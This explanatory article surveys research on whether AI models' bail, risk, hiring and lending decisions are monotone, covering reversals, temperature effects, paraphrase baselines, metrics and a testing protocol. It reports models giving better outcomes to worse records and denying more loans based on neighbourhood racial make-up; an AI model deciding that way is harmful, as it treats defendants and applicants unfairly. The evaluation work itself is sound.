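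Fluri and colleagues consider it "inherently unacceptable" in any real use if even one defendant could be "better off if they commit more crimes", however low the overall rate. In their blog post, they call the result an alignment failure, meaning that the model does not reliably follow human values. They also see bail as practice for testing models on harder moral questions, where people cannot agree on the right answer.

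If ten strict reversals among 1,560 suspects were the true rate, a court that handles 10,000 defendants a year would see about 64. These would not be 64 wrong decisions about real people, because one defendant in each pair is invented and the model's mistake may be about him. However, the files contain so few facts that some invented files will match a real person's. Avoiding reversals is only a minimum standard, since a model that refuses bail to everyone also meets it.

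### Earlier tests on the same defendants

Christakis and colleagues had shown a year earlier, using COMPAS data, that decisions can be inconsistent even when the files are simple. They trained two small models to rate defendants as low, medium or high risk. One was a neural network with three layers of 12, 9 and 9 artificial neurons, and the other was a decision tree that rated each defendant after at most eight questions. The network was 74% accurate and the tree 72%.

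The team designed a language called Nomos to specify what they expected of the models. Each specification has a condition on the inputs, code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs. The software generates a test program from each specification, such as the one described earlier that adds up to ten felonies to a defendant's record and checks that the risk rating does not fall. That program skips copies of the record with more than 20 felonies and counts duplicate violations only once.

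There were 12 such requirements for COMPAS, covering six facts that the software could make worse or better. Christakis and colleagues ran 5,000 tests of each requirement, repeated the whole process with ten different random starting points, and averaged the number of distinct violations:

| Fact changed | Network, fact made worse | Network, fact made better | Tree, fact made worse | Tree, fact made better |
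|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior crimes | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| Other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| Repeat offender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violent repeat offender | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The network broke seven of the 12 requirements and the tree broke six. Chance cannot explain these results, because both trained models always give the same rating to the same defendant. The more accurate model had about three times as many violations as the other, 960 against 295. The row of zeros for repeat offenders offers limited reassurance, because Christakis and colleagues found that this fact almost never affected either model's rating, so changing it could hardly cause a reversal.

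Adding misdemeanours lowered the network's risk rating in about 12% of tests, while removing them raised it in fewer than one test in a thousand. One likely reason is that adding several offences at once can create a defendant unlike almost anyone in the training data, so the network had few similar cases to learn from. Fluri and colleagues made smaller changes to the numbers of past crimes, which may partly explain why they found fewer violations.

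The two models learned from the same data, but different facts caused their violations. Added misdemeanours caused most of the network's violations and none of the tree's, while prior crimes caused most of the tree's and hardly any of the network's. This is evidence against a real dip in the risk of reoffending, which both models would be expected to pick up at the same place. One model could have found a true pattern that the other missed, but more likely each model's fit had its own irregularities.

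Christakis and colleagues also tested other kinds of input, and the results give some support to the idea that simpler files lead to fewer reversals. A network that judged whether hotel reviews were positive or negative failed about 16% of its tests, compared with 1.6% for the COMPAS network. When the software added more complaints to a review, the verdict changed from negative to positive in about 795 of 5,000 tests. Reviews are free text, so they can vary far more than a short criminal record.

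Simple inputs may make reversals rarer, but other results do not fit that pattern as well. A network that read handwritten digits from images failed only about 22 tests in 5,000, although an image contains much more information than a criminal record. That network was tested on a different requirement, that it should recognise a sharp image if it had recognised a blurred copy. Simple inputs also do not rule reversals out. Two models trained on German credit records, which are about as simple as the COMPAS ones, each broke six of ten requirements. In some tests, an applicant became more likely to receive credit after the software made their credit history worse.

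### Searching for reversals instead of sampling

Fluri and colleagues and Christakis and colleagues both created their bail and risk variants at random. Sharma and Wehrheim had already found in 2020 that a directed search can uncover reversals that random tests miss. Their method needs only a model's answers, so it works without any knowledge of how the model computes them:

1. Ask the model to decide many cases, most of them random, and train a decision tree to imitate its answers.
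2. Translate the tree into logical formulas and give them to Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The conditions describe a reversal: two cases that differ only in the chosen features, with the worse decision going to the better case.
3. Give the pair that Z3 finds to the real model. If the real model's answers also move the wrong way, the search has succeeded.
4. If they don't, look for similar pairs by ruling out values that Z3 has already used, or by forcing it to take different branches of the tree, and try those.
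5. If none of the pairs works, add the real model's answers to the tree's training data, train the tree again and return to step 2.

The decision tree shows where reversals are likely. In the toy loan example described earlier, Z3 immediately returns the two applicants with contract lengths of 9 and 10. If the tester rules out 9, Z3 moves on to 8 and then to 7. An inaccurate tree can waste time but cannot produce a false alarm, because the method reports a reversal only after confirming it on the real model. The method can still miss reversals, because even if Z3 proves that the tree has none, the real model may have some where the tree imitates it badly.

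Sharma and Wehrheim tried this on 90 models, made by applying nine learning methods to ten datasets. The datasets covered subjects such as income, diabetes and house prices, but did not include COMPAS. Sharma and Wehrheim compared their search with two kinds of random testing, allowing each about 1,000 test pairs per model. Their search found reversals in 68 models. Adaptive random testing, which spreads its pairs as widely as possible, found them in 58, and an ordinary random testing tool in 42.

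The random methods found reversals in nine models where the directed search failed, bringing the total to at least 77 of the 90. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate, and Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the trees imitated these models poorly. Only the directed search found reversals in two models built with LightGBM, a learning method that the researchers had set to produce monotone models. Those reversals were so rare that the random pairs never included one.

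Fluri and colleagues tested ten random variants per defendant, so they probably missed some of GPT-3.5-turbo's reversals. In the same paper's chess experiments, they found up to nine times as many failures when they replaced random sampling with a directed search. Nobody seems to have tried Sharma and Wehrheim's method on bail decisions by a language model, although it would suit a file with seven facts well. The main obstacle is that the method assumes a model always gives the same answer to the same case, so a tester would first have to run each prompt several times to settle on an answer.

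### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the bail test on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the rates describe a single model from 2023 and cannot show whether current models make the same mistake more or less often.

The closest later studies have language models predict reoffending but examine other qualities of the predictions. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) compared GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo with COMPAS and with the majority vote of the people in Dressel and Farid's study. It ran all three models at temperature 0 and examined, among other things, how adding a defendant's race or photograph affected their predictions. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) includes COMPAS among a range of decisions based on tables of facts, and mainly measures accuracy. *AgenticSimLaw* has language models play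 the participants in a juvenile court and debate whether a young offender will be rearrested within three years, but its records come from a different dataset.

A model could do well in any of these studies and still reverse some of its decisions when a record gets worse. Testing for this would take little work, because Fluri and colleagues have published their data and code, and the original files and their variants come to 17,160 prompts per run at a given setting. A rerun could also record each answer separately and note which attribute had changed, so readers could distinguish a repeated preference for the worse record from a single stray answer.

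## Telling a reversal from random variation

If a rerun of the bail test asked for each decision only once, any reversal it found could be due to chance. To learn whether the model tends to favour the worse record, a tester has to ask for each decision repeatedly and compare how often the model approves each record.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Let p be the approval probability for a case and p′ the approval probability for a worse version of it, with the same model and settings. There is a reversal in probabilities if

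p′ > p

If a tester runs each file only once and the two runs are independent, they produce the wrong-way pair (NO for the better file, YES for the worse) with probability (1 − p) × p′, and the right-way pair (YES, then NO) with probability p × (1 − p′). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(1 − p)p′ − p(1 − p′) = p′ − p

In the long run, wrong-way pairs therefore outnumber right-way pairs if and only if there is a reversal in the probabilities. The number of wrong-way pairs alone is not enough to identify a reversal, because ten would be worrying if there were no right-way pairs but unremarkable if there were several hundred. The published bail results list only the wrong-way pairs, so nobody can use them to make this comparison.

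### What temperature does to a one-word decision

Suppose a model must answer with a single token, YES or NO. It computes a score for each, and the software turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. If z is the score for YES minus the score for NO, the approval probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

At temperature 1, z is the log-odds of approval, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A z of zero means an even chance, and a positive z means approval is more likely than refusal.

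If a third conviction moves a borderline defendant's z from 0.1 to −0.1, the approval probability at temperature 1 falls from 52.5% to 47.5%, so the model is monotone. When each file is run once, the model still answers NO with two convictions and YES with three in 0.475 × 0.475, or about 23%, of attempts. If the third conviction instead moves z from −0.1 to 0.1, the reversal is real, and the same pair of answers appears in 0.525 × 0.525, or about 28%, of attempts.

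| Temperature | Wrong-way pairs from the monotone model | Wrong-way pairs from the model with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 53% |
| approaching 0 | 0% | 100% |

One pair of answers is enough for a tester to tell these two models apart at temperatures near 0, but it barely helps at temperature 1.

Temperature cannot change the direction of the effect in this example. The approval probability p always rises with z/T, and dividing both files' z values by the same positive T keeps them in the same order. If the worse file has the lower z, it has the lower approval probability at every temperature above 0. Lowering the temperature widens the gap between the two files, from 5 percentage points at temperature 1 to 10 at 0.5 and 46 at 0.1.

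The argument fails when the model writes out its reasoning first, because temperature then also affects which reasoning it writes. Suppose that at temperature 1, for the man with two convictions, the model starts by discussing his record 40% of the time and refuses bail. It starts with his job or his family 30% of the time each, and approves. For the same man with three convictions, it starts with his job 45% of the time and approves, and starts with the number of convictions (30%) or the new charge (25%) and refuses. The probability of approval falls from 60% to 45%, so there is no reversal at temperature 1. At temperature 0, however, the model would always choose the most likely opening, so it would refuse bail with two convictions and approve it with three.

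At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable opening. With two convictions it discusses the record and refuses, and with three it discusses the job and approves. The model, which is monotone at temperature 1, now reverses every time. A model that reverses at temperature 1 can also become monotone at temperature 0. Even a one-word decision can change direction with temperature if the model has a third option, such as "undecided", because the probability of not answering YES is then split between two tokens. A test at one temperature is therefore weak evidence about a system that runs at another.

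### How stray answers add up

Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of approving bail on any run, whatever the record. It has no reversal in probabilities. A tester takes the suspects it refused, gives it five worse versions of each file, and flags a suspect if any of the five gets an approval. The share of refused suspects flagged is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

With ten worse versions the share would be 9.6%, and with 50 it would be 39%. Fluri and colleagues also used five worse variants per suspect, so stray answers this rare could produce a rate close to the 5% in their bail test even if committing another crime improved nobody's chances. However, their figure also covers moves to "undecided" and suspects whom the model first approved.

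### The forecasting tests of 2023

Fluri and colleagues did more to control for randomness in the forecasting part of the same paper. They tested March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record or the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. The models forecast each quantity for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040.

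To score the five forecasts, the team used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the forecasts with the order they should have. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the exact opposite of the other. The size of a violation is

(1 − ρ) / 2

which runs from 0 to 1, and the team called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. Swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years gives only 0.05. Moving one forecast three places out of order gives 0.3, which counts as strong.

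| Model | Strong violations at temperature 0 | Strong violations at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4 | 16.0% | 12.0% |

The measure slightly penalises flat forecasts even when they are consistent. A forecaster who expects the 100-metre record to stand until 2036 and fall by 2040 has made consistent forecasts, but the ties reduce ρ to 0.71 and produce a violation of 0.15. Ties alone never push a violation above 0.2 (if all five forecasts are equal, ρ is undefined), so the counts of strong violations are more reliable than the average sizes the paper also reports.

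The drop at the higher temperature is hard to interpret. Fluri and colleagues ran each question three times at temperature 0 and six times at temperature 0.5, and used the median. A median of six runs varies less than a median of three from the same model, so the extra runs may account for some of the drop.

They also measured how much inconsistency randomness produces by itself. In a separate test, they had asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the probability of the same event in four different wordings. Around 30% of the sets of four answers contained a strong violation, meaning that two of the estimates differed by more than 0.2. When they asked one wording four times instead, strong violations fell to 6%, and they concluded that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the original test.

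This control covers only the paraphrase test. For the questions about records and totals, the paper shows the spread of six GPT-4 runs for a few examples. In some of these, a line that moved only in the right direction could pass through the spread for every year, so randomness might explain the violation. In at least one example, no such line could.

Fluri and colleagues think that random inconsistency should count against a model if the stakes are high. They are right that a defendant jailed because of a random error is treated as badly as one jailed because of a stable flaw. But the two faults need different fixes. Taking the majority answer from many runs, for example, would suppress stray answers but make a stable reversal appear every time.

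### Variation at temperature 0

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. These figures count any difference in the text, even a comma, so the share of changed decisions is presumably smaller.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes such variation to hardware, in particular to how graphics processors do many calculations at once. The order of additions can differ between runs, and because the processor rounds intermediate results, the totals can differ slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant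 between about 0.2 and 0.8.

At temperature 0, a small shift matters only if it changes which token is the most probable. That could happen in the borderline bail case, where YES has a probability of 52.5%. So the cases most exposed to hardware noise are also those where one more conviction is most likely to change the answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* points out that long replies are more exposed than short ones, because each extra token is another place where two runs can diverge. This applies to models that reason for several pages before deciding.

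### Models without a temperature setting

Like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, some other models do not let testers choose the temperature. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message saying that only the default value, 1, is allowed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out and says that the models' reasoning is always on.

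OpenAI also tells developers who use GPT-6 with reasoning to remove the options that return token probabilities. If a model answers in one word, these probabilities let a tester read the probability of YES directly instead of estimating it from repeated runs. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, recommend such readings for models that grade other models' work. They had 12 models grade the same responses ten times at temperature 0.7, and even the most consistent gave their most common grade only 70–80% of the time. The probability of "yes" after the prompt varies only through hardware noise. But if the model reasons first, the probability of YES at the end depends on that particular reasoning, so estimating the overall probability of approval would still take many runs.

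Some new products, called "System One" decision models, choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) audited these models, along with general models prompted to answer in the same format. It found that the order of the options is another source of variation. Changing the order altered between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model, and could also alter answers to a prompt that asks for "YES or NO".

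The audit also found that Jev, a commercial model, chose the "unknown" option on 99.5% of questions that lacked the information to answer them, but the probabilities it gave to the other options still leaned towards stereotypes. A bail model could similarly answer "undecided" for both versions of a file while giving the worse version a higher probability of YES.

When a model's settings and probabilities are both hidden, the remaining method is to repeat the runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* ran GPT-5 three times to write software tests for 43 requirements. For 33 of them, all three runs produced the same number of valid tests. Three runs can show that answers vary, but they give only a rough estimate of an approval probability. If a model approves in one run out of three, its true approval probability could be 10% or 80%.

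### Harmless rewording as a baseline

Repeating a prompt measures how much answers vary when the text stays the same. But adding a conviction changes the text, and models can react to the change of wording as well as to the new fact. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that testers must separate the two effects. From MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, they took 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant and swapped every gendered word. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Some of those changes may be reactions to the new wording, so the figure alone doesn't show that the model treats men and women differently.

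They then kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence of each question, and the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference between 14.9% and 14.1% could be chance (p = 0.27). The model's diagnoses are clearly unreliable, but the experiment does not show that gender is the reason.

A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038), so gender did seem to affect this model's answers. But rewording alone would account for about four-fifths of the 7.4%.

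The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit being tested. With a small Llama model, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase each question until the share of changed tokens was close to that of the gender swap. For one short description of a patient, the swap altered one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". A test that changes "two" convictions to "three" would need an equally small paraphrase as its control.

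Most of the effects that Yang and colleagues re-examined from earlier research were no longer significant when compared with the paraphrase baseline. Earlier researchers had rewritten the 100 patient descriptions in MedPerturb to change the patient's gender or writing style, and had concluded that these changes influenced models' treatment decisions. Against the baseline, only 5 of 120 statistical tests remained significant, all for one small model and patients who wrote in emotional language. DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as lending, gave a similar result. The raw effects on two Llama models were as large as one unit of log-odds, enough to move a 50% chance of approval to 73%, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons was significant against the baseline.

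Repeated runs would not have revealed this. For MedPerturb, the team also drew ten answers to every prompt and shuffled the answers to the original and edited versions together to see how large a difference chance could produce. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repetition alone would produce, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain all of the drop from 14 to 2.

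A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident, especially in medicine, where "somewhat intense" and "fairly intense" pain may differ slightly. This makes the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect. A result no larger than the baseline is therefore weak evidence that the fact has no effect, particularly with only 100 cases.

Yang and colleagues could count every change of answer because the gender swap tests invariance, but a test of monotonicity, including its baseline, should count only moves towards approval. Suppose harmless rewording turns 3% of refusals into approvals. If the new wording also adds a conviction, the rate should fall below 3% for a model that gives weight to criminal records. If the rate is still 3%, the model is probably ignoring the conviction. If it is well above 3%, the conviction seems to be helping the defendant.

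### Metrics with and without a direction

Yang and colleagues compare six ways to measure how far an edit changes a model's output. The flip rate is the share of answers that change, so it misses any shift that leaves the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of YES from 95% to 85%.

Two other metrics use the probabilities themselves. If P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is

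KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

It is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows without limit as they move apart. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both sets of probabilities with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 to 1, and the fall from 95% to 85% gives a value of about 0.02. A rise from 85% to 95% gives the same value, so the JSD cannot distinguish a reversal from a proper response.

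Mutual information and the phi coefficient measure how well the answer to the original predicts the answer to the edited version, over a whole set of cases. Let p₁₁ be the share of cases with YES both times, p₁₀ the share that go from YES to NO, and so on. Phi is

φ = (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / √(p₁· p₀· p·₁ p·₀)

where the terms under the root are the overall shares of YES and NO before and after the edit. It is 1 if the answers always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if the edit tends to switch them. Exchanging p₁₀ and p₀₁ changes neither φ nor the mutual information. Suppose a worse record turns 10% of all answers from YES to NO and 2% from NO to YES. These metrics would give the same result if the figures were the other way round and most of the changes were reversals.

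The sixth metric, a regression coefficient, does have a direction. Applied to bail, let dᵢ be +1 if the edit makes record i worse and −1 if it makes it better, and let Δᵢ be the resulting change in the log-odds of approval. The model to fit is

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is random error. The estimate of β is the average change in log-odds when a record gets worse, with the sign reversed for records that got better. Monotonicity implies that β should not be positive, so a tester looks for evidence of reversals by testing β ≤ 0 against β > 0.

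Yang and colleagues tried the method on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asking two Qwen3 models to name each person's profession. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. But the models usually gave their answers such high probabilities that swapping the gender changed the answer less than one percentage point more often than paraphrasing did. A tester who counted only changed answers could therefore have concluded that the models were unbiased.

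Simulations by the same team confirm that KL and JSD detect much smaller effects than the flip rate, mutual information or phi. The difference is greatest when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. When the model answered yes in 99 out of 100 cases, neither mutual information nor phi detected an effect of any size. A model that refuses bail to almost everyone would be just as hard to test by counting flips.

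The regression has a serious weakness as a test for reversals because it measures an average. Suppose a third conviction lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.5 for 95 defendants and raises them by 1.0 for five others. The average change is −0.425, which is in the right direction and hides the five reversals. A positive β would show that worse records help on average, but few models are likely to have such a gross fault. Finding reversals that affect a minority of defendants requires testing each case.

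### A protocol for testing a model

These steps combine the controls from the experiments with the definition in probabilities:

1. **Make the variants.** Choose edits that clearly make the case worse, change one fact at a time and alter as few words as possible. Include several steps, such as one, two, three and four convictions, and compare each with the next.
2. **Write several wordings.** Prepare at least five paraphrases of each file and put both versions of the fact into every one. Swap the order of YES and NO in half of them.
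3. **Use the settings of the real system.** Record the exact model version, the temperature if there is one, and the amount of reasoning. Run the better and worse files in mixed order, so that a change in the provider's software or hardware affects both equally.
4. **Screen the pairs.** Run every file about ten times and list the pairs in which the worse version got more approvals.
5. **Measure the noise baseline.** Run the unedited file repeatedly and in its different wordings, and record how often a refusal becomes an approval without any change in the facts.
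6. **Test the listed pairs again with new runs.** The screening runs cannot serve as evidence, because the list favours pairs in which chance happened to push the answers the wrong way. Use a one-sided test of whether the worse file has the higher approval probability.

Using five wordings guards against a reversal that depends on one phrase. If an added conviction had no real effect, the approval share would be equally likely to rise or fall in each wording (leaving ties aside), and the chance of a rise in all five would be 1 in 32. Yang and colleagues mention varying the wording and checking that the effect is stable as one of the established ways to deal with an edit that changes several things at once. Running a single wording thousands of times would not provide this check, because every run would share that wording's peculiarities.

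The number of runs depends mostly on the gap between the two approval probabilities. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real reversal, each file needs approximately

n = 6.18 × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

| Approval probability, better file | Approval probability, worse file | Runs of each file |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 52.5% | 1,234 |
| 45% | 55% | 307 |
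| 40% | 60% | 75 |
| 30% | 70% | 17 |

The first row shows the borderline defendant from the temperature example, at temperature 1. Few testers will want to pay for 1,234 runs of each file to confirm a gap of 5 percentage points, so they should decide beforehand on the smallest reversal that would matter.

Testing many pairs takes more runs of each file, because false alarms accumulate. Among 1,000 pairs with no difference in approval probability, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about 50. If screening leaves 50 pairs to retest, a common approach, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by 50 and test each pair at a 0.1% error rate. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% then takes 186 runs of each file instead of 75, or 18,600 runs in all, slightly more than one pass through the files and variants of the 2023 bail test.

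If a tester checks N randomly chosen pairs and finds no reversals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one pair in 1,000 contains a reversal, the tester therefore needs to check about 3,000 pairs and find none, running each pair enough times to detect a reversal if there is one.

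## Tests in hiring, lending and economic choice

No published test of language models in hiring or lending appears to follow all of these steps, but several recent studies follow some of them and use newer models than the bail experiment did. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, most models sometimes failed to prefer a plainly better job candidate, while in another, twelve models always preferred a plainly better investment.

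### Choosing the better of two resumes

Past hiring decisions are a poor standard for judging resume screening, because the people who made them may have been wrong or biased. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, instead created pairs of resumes in which one candidate was known to be better qualified. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from Greenhouse, a recruitment platform, and had language models sort each job's qualifications into required and preferred ones. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a base resume with exactly the required qualifications. Removing one, two or three of these at random produced a weaker candidate, and adding the same number of preferred qualifications a stronger one.

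Let f(c) be everything on the resume of candidate c, and let X⁺ be the qualifications that matter for the job. The ranking rule is

f(c) ∩ X⁺ ⊃ f(c′) ∩ X⁺ ⟹ c is better than c′

If one candidate has every relevant qualification that another has, and at least one more, the first is the better candidate. This rule does not rank any other pairs. The qualifications come from the employer's own list, so an extra one is unlikely to count against a candidate. Someone whose resume omits a skill may still have it, but the employer has better evidence that the candidate who lists it does.

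Each model saw two resumes in random order and could choose one or decline to choose. Criterion validity is the share of pairs in which it chose the stronger candidate:

criterion validity = pairs with the stronger candidate chosen / all pairs

Random guessing would score 50%. The table averages the results for the resumes written by Gemini and by Claude. The last column is each model's overall error rate multiplied by the share of its errors in which it chose the weaker candidate, so its figures are approximate.

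| Model | Validity, one qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Weaker candidate chosen, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 98% | 99% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 96% | 99% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 95% | 98% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 93% | 97% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 95% | 98% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 89% | 93% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 76% | 77% | 17.8% |
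| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 82% | 92% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 72% | 82% | 2.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average of 96%. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and the newer and larger ones generally scored higher, so current models may do better. Differences of one qualification were the hardest to detect, and Castleman and colleagues suspect that these are common among applicants for competitive jobs.

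In the median model, 93% of the errors were what Castleman and colleagues call unjustified abstentions, in which the model declined to choose although one candidate was clearly better. Because these abstentions count as errors, Llama 3.3 70B could score worse than chance on the closest pairs while rarely choosing the weaker candidate. Criterion validity is therefore a stricter requirement than monotonicity, which allows a better case and a worse one to receive the same answer. Only the last column of the table resembles a count of reversals.

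Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, since 65% of its errors were choices of the weaker candidate. It may have been choosing partly at random. Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs with equal qualifications but different signs of race or gender, such as names, where the right response was to decline to choose. On the software engineering pairs, Llama 3.1 8B chose someone 82% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5. Some of the models' explanations cited "better formatting" for resumes with similar formatting. A model that picks people for such reasons will sometimes pick the weaker candidate, even if it gives some weight to every qualification.

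The team checked 54 of the unequal pairs by hand. Removing those with faulty or trivial edits changed no model's criterion validity by more than three percentage points. They also repeated the test with real, anonymised resumes posted on Reddit, adding and removing qualifications in the same way. For software engineers, criterion validity fell by nine points on average, mostly because unjustified abstentions rose by ten. Eight of the nine models chose the weaker candidate in at most about 1% of these pairs.

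### One comparison or two decisions

The bail test had the model decide each file without seeing the other version, while the resume test put both versions in the same prompt. Suppose a resume lists two programming languages, and a tester makes a copy that lists only one. A model that reads them separately might reject the full resume and approve the copy, which is a reversal. If the same model sees them side by side, it may well choose the full resume, because the missing language is easy to spot.

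Conversely, a model might choose the weaker copy in a direct comparison but approve both when it reads them separately, so its separate decisions show no reversal. Neither test can replace the other, because only a direct comparison depends on both files at once. A model with perfect criterion validity could still produce reversals in a system that accepts or rejects applicants one by one.

A wrong choice identifies the mistake more precisely than a reversal does. Choosing the weaker candidate is an error whether or not either deserves the job, whereas a reversal proves only that at least one of two decisions is wrong. Running both tests on the same resumes would also help locate the fault. If a model reliably picks the stronger resume but reverses when it reads them separately, it can rank the two but errs in deciding single cases.

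*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) came closer to testing separate decisions, because the models scored one resume at a time and the researchers compared the scores afterwards. They took 17 occupations from O*NET, an American database of jobs, and invented six candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs. The other 22% includes ties, so the weaker candidate scored higher in at most 22% of pairs.

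These scores also depended heavily on presentation. Chen and Xiao wrote each resume in its original bullet points and in four other forms: wordier, in paragraphs, polished in the style of AI writing, and with the layout errors that file conversion can cause. A program discarded any version that had lost required facts or gained unsupported skills. Changing only the presentation altered the outcome of 29.6% of the best model's comparisons and between 28.5% and 45.6% of the other models' comparisons.

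Those figures overstate the number of serious changes. They include moves to or from a tie, and about a fifth of the pairs contain two candidates from the same level, who have no right order. A change can also correct an earlier mistake. Even so, anyone who adds a qualification to a resume and lets a language model rewrite the rest cannot tell whether the qualification or the rewriting changed the score. The noise baseline for resumes is so high that a test that scores each resume separately needs to limit its edits to a few words.

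The format of the prompt also mattered. When Chen and Xiao sent Llama 3.1 plain text instead of the chat format it was trained on, its validity fell from 78% to 62%. The validity of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 58% to 29%. Prompts in the wrong format could therefore make a model seem much worse at ranking candidates than it is in normal use.

### Approval by credit score

Tests of lending have mostly measured whether better applicants get more approvals on average. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B invented mortgage applications. Each included a name, a credit score in one of 20 ranges, an income, a loan amount, a county and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The model could answer only A for approve or B for deny. It approved about 27% of applications. The approval rate and the decision margin (the model's score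 for A minus its score for B) both rose steadily with credit scores above roughly 600. When the model instead rated applications from 0 to 9, the average rating also rose with the credit score.

The version of Gemma that had not been trained to follow instructions showed no such trend, because it approved everyone and so could never produce a reversal.

A rising approval rate, like the average effect in a regression, can hide reversals in individual cases. Suppose a tester raises the credit scores of 100 mortgage applicants from 650 to 670 and changes nothing else. If the model then approves 12 people it had refused and refuses 4 it had approved, the approval rate rises by eight percentage points, even though four applicants lost their approval because their scores improved.

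Another reason the graph by Tripathy and Buckmann cannot reveal such cases is that applications with different credit scores also differ in income and loan amount. The researchers could easily add a case-by-case test by running each of the 1,500 applicant profiles at all 20 credit scores. This would take 30,000 prompts, and one run of each would be nearly enough because the researchers can read the model's scores directly. They could do the same for income, which they varied but did not plot.

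Their experiment provides a baseline for that test. Each profile appeared twice, once with a name common among Black Americans and once with a name common among White Americans. Only 22 of the 1,500 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the White name and 10 favouring the Black name, a split that chance easily explains (p = 0.83). Changing the name therefore changed fewer than 1% of decisions in each direction. If raising the credit score caused many more refusals than that, the change in wording alone would be unlikely to explain them.

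Some models react much more strongly to facts outside an applicant's finances. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four models 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. Each model received every application twice at temperature 0, with the applicant's details unchanged. One version included data for the real neighbourhood, where a large share of residents belonged to a racial minority, and the other used data for a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% with the real neighbourhood's data and 34.0% with the White neighbourhood's data. Three of the four models showed clear gaps, and Mistral 7B showed almost none.

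This is a test of invariance, because neither neighbourhood makes the applicant a better borrower. An effect of address matters for monotonicity because a tester who compares two different people could mistake it for the effect of their finances. It could also lead the model to favour a financially weaker applicant over a stronger one from another neighbourhood, even if the model never became more favourable when a single applicant's finances got worse.

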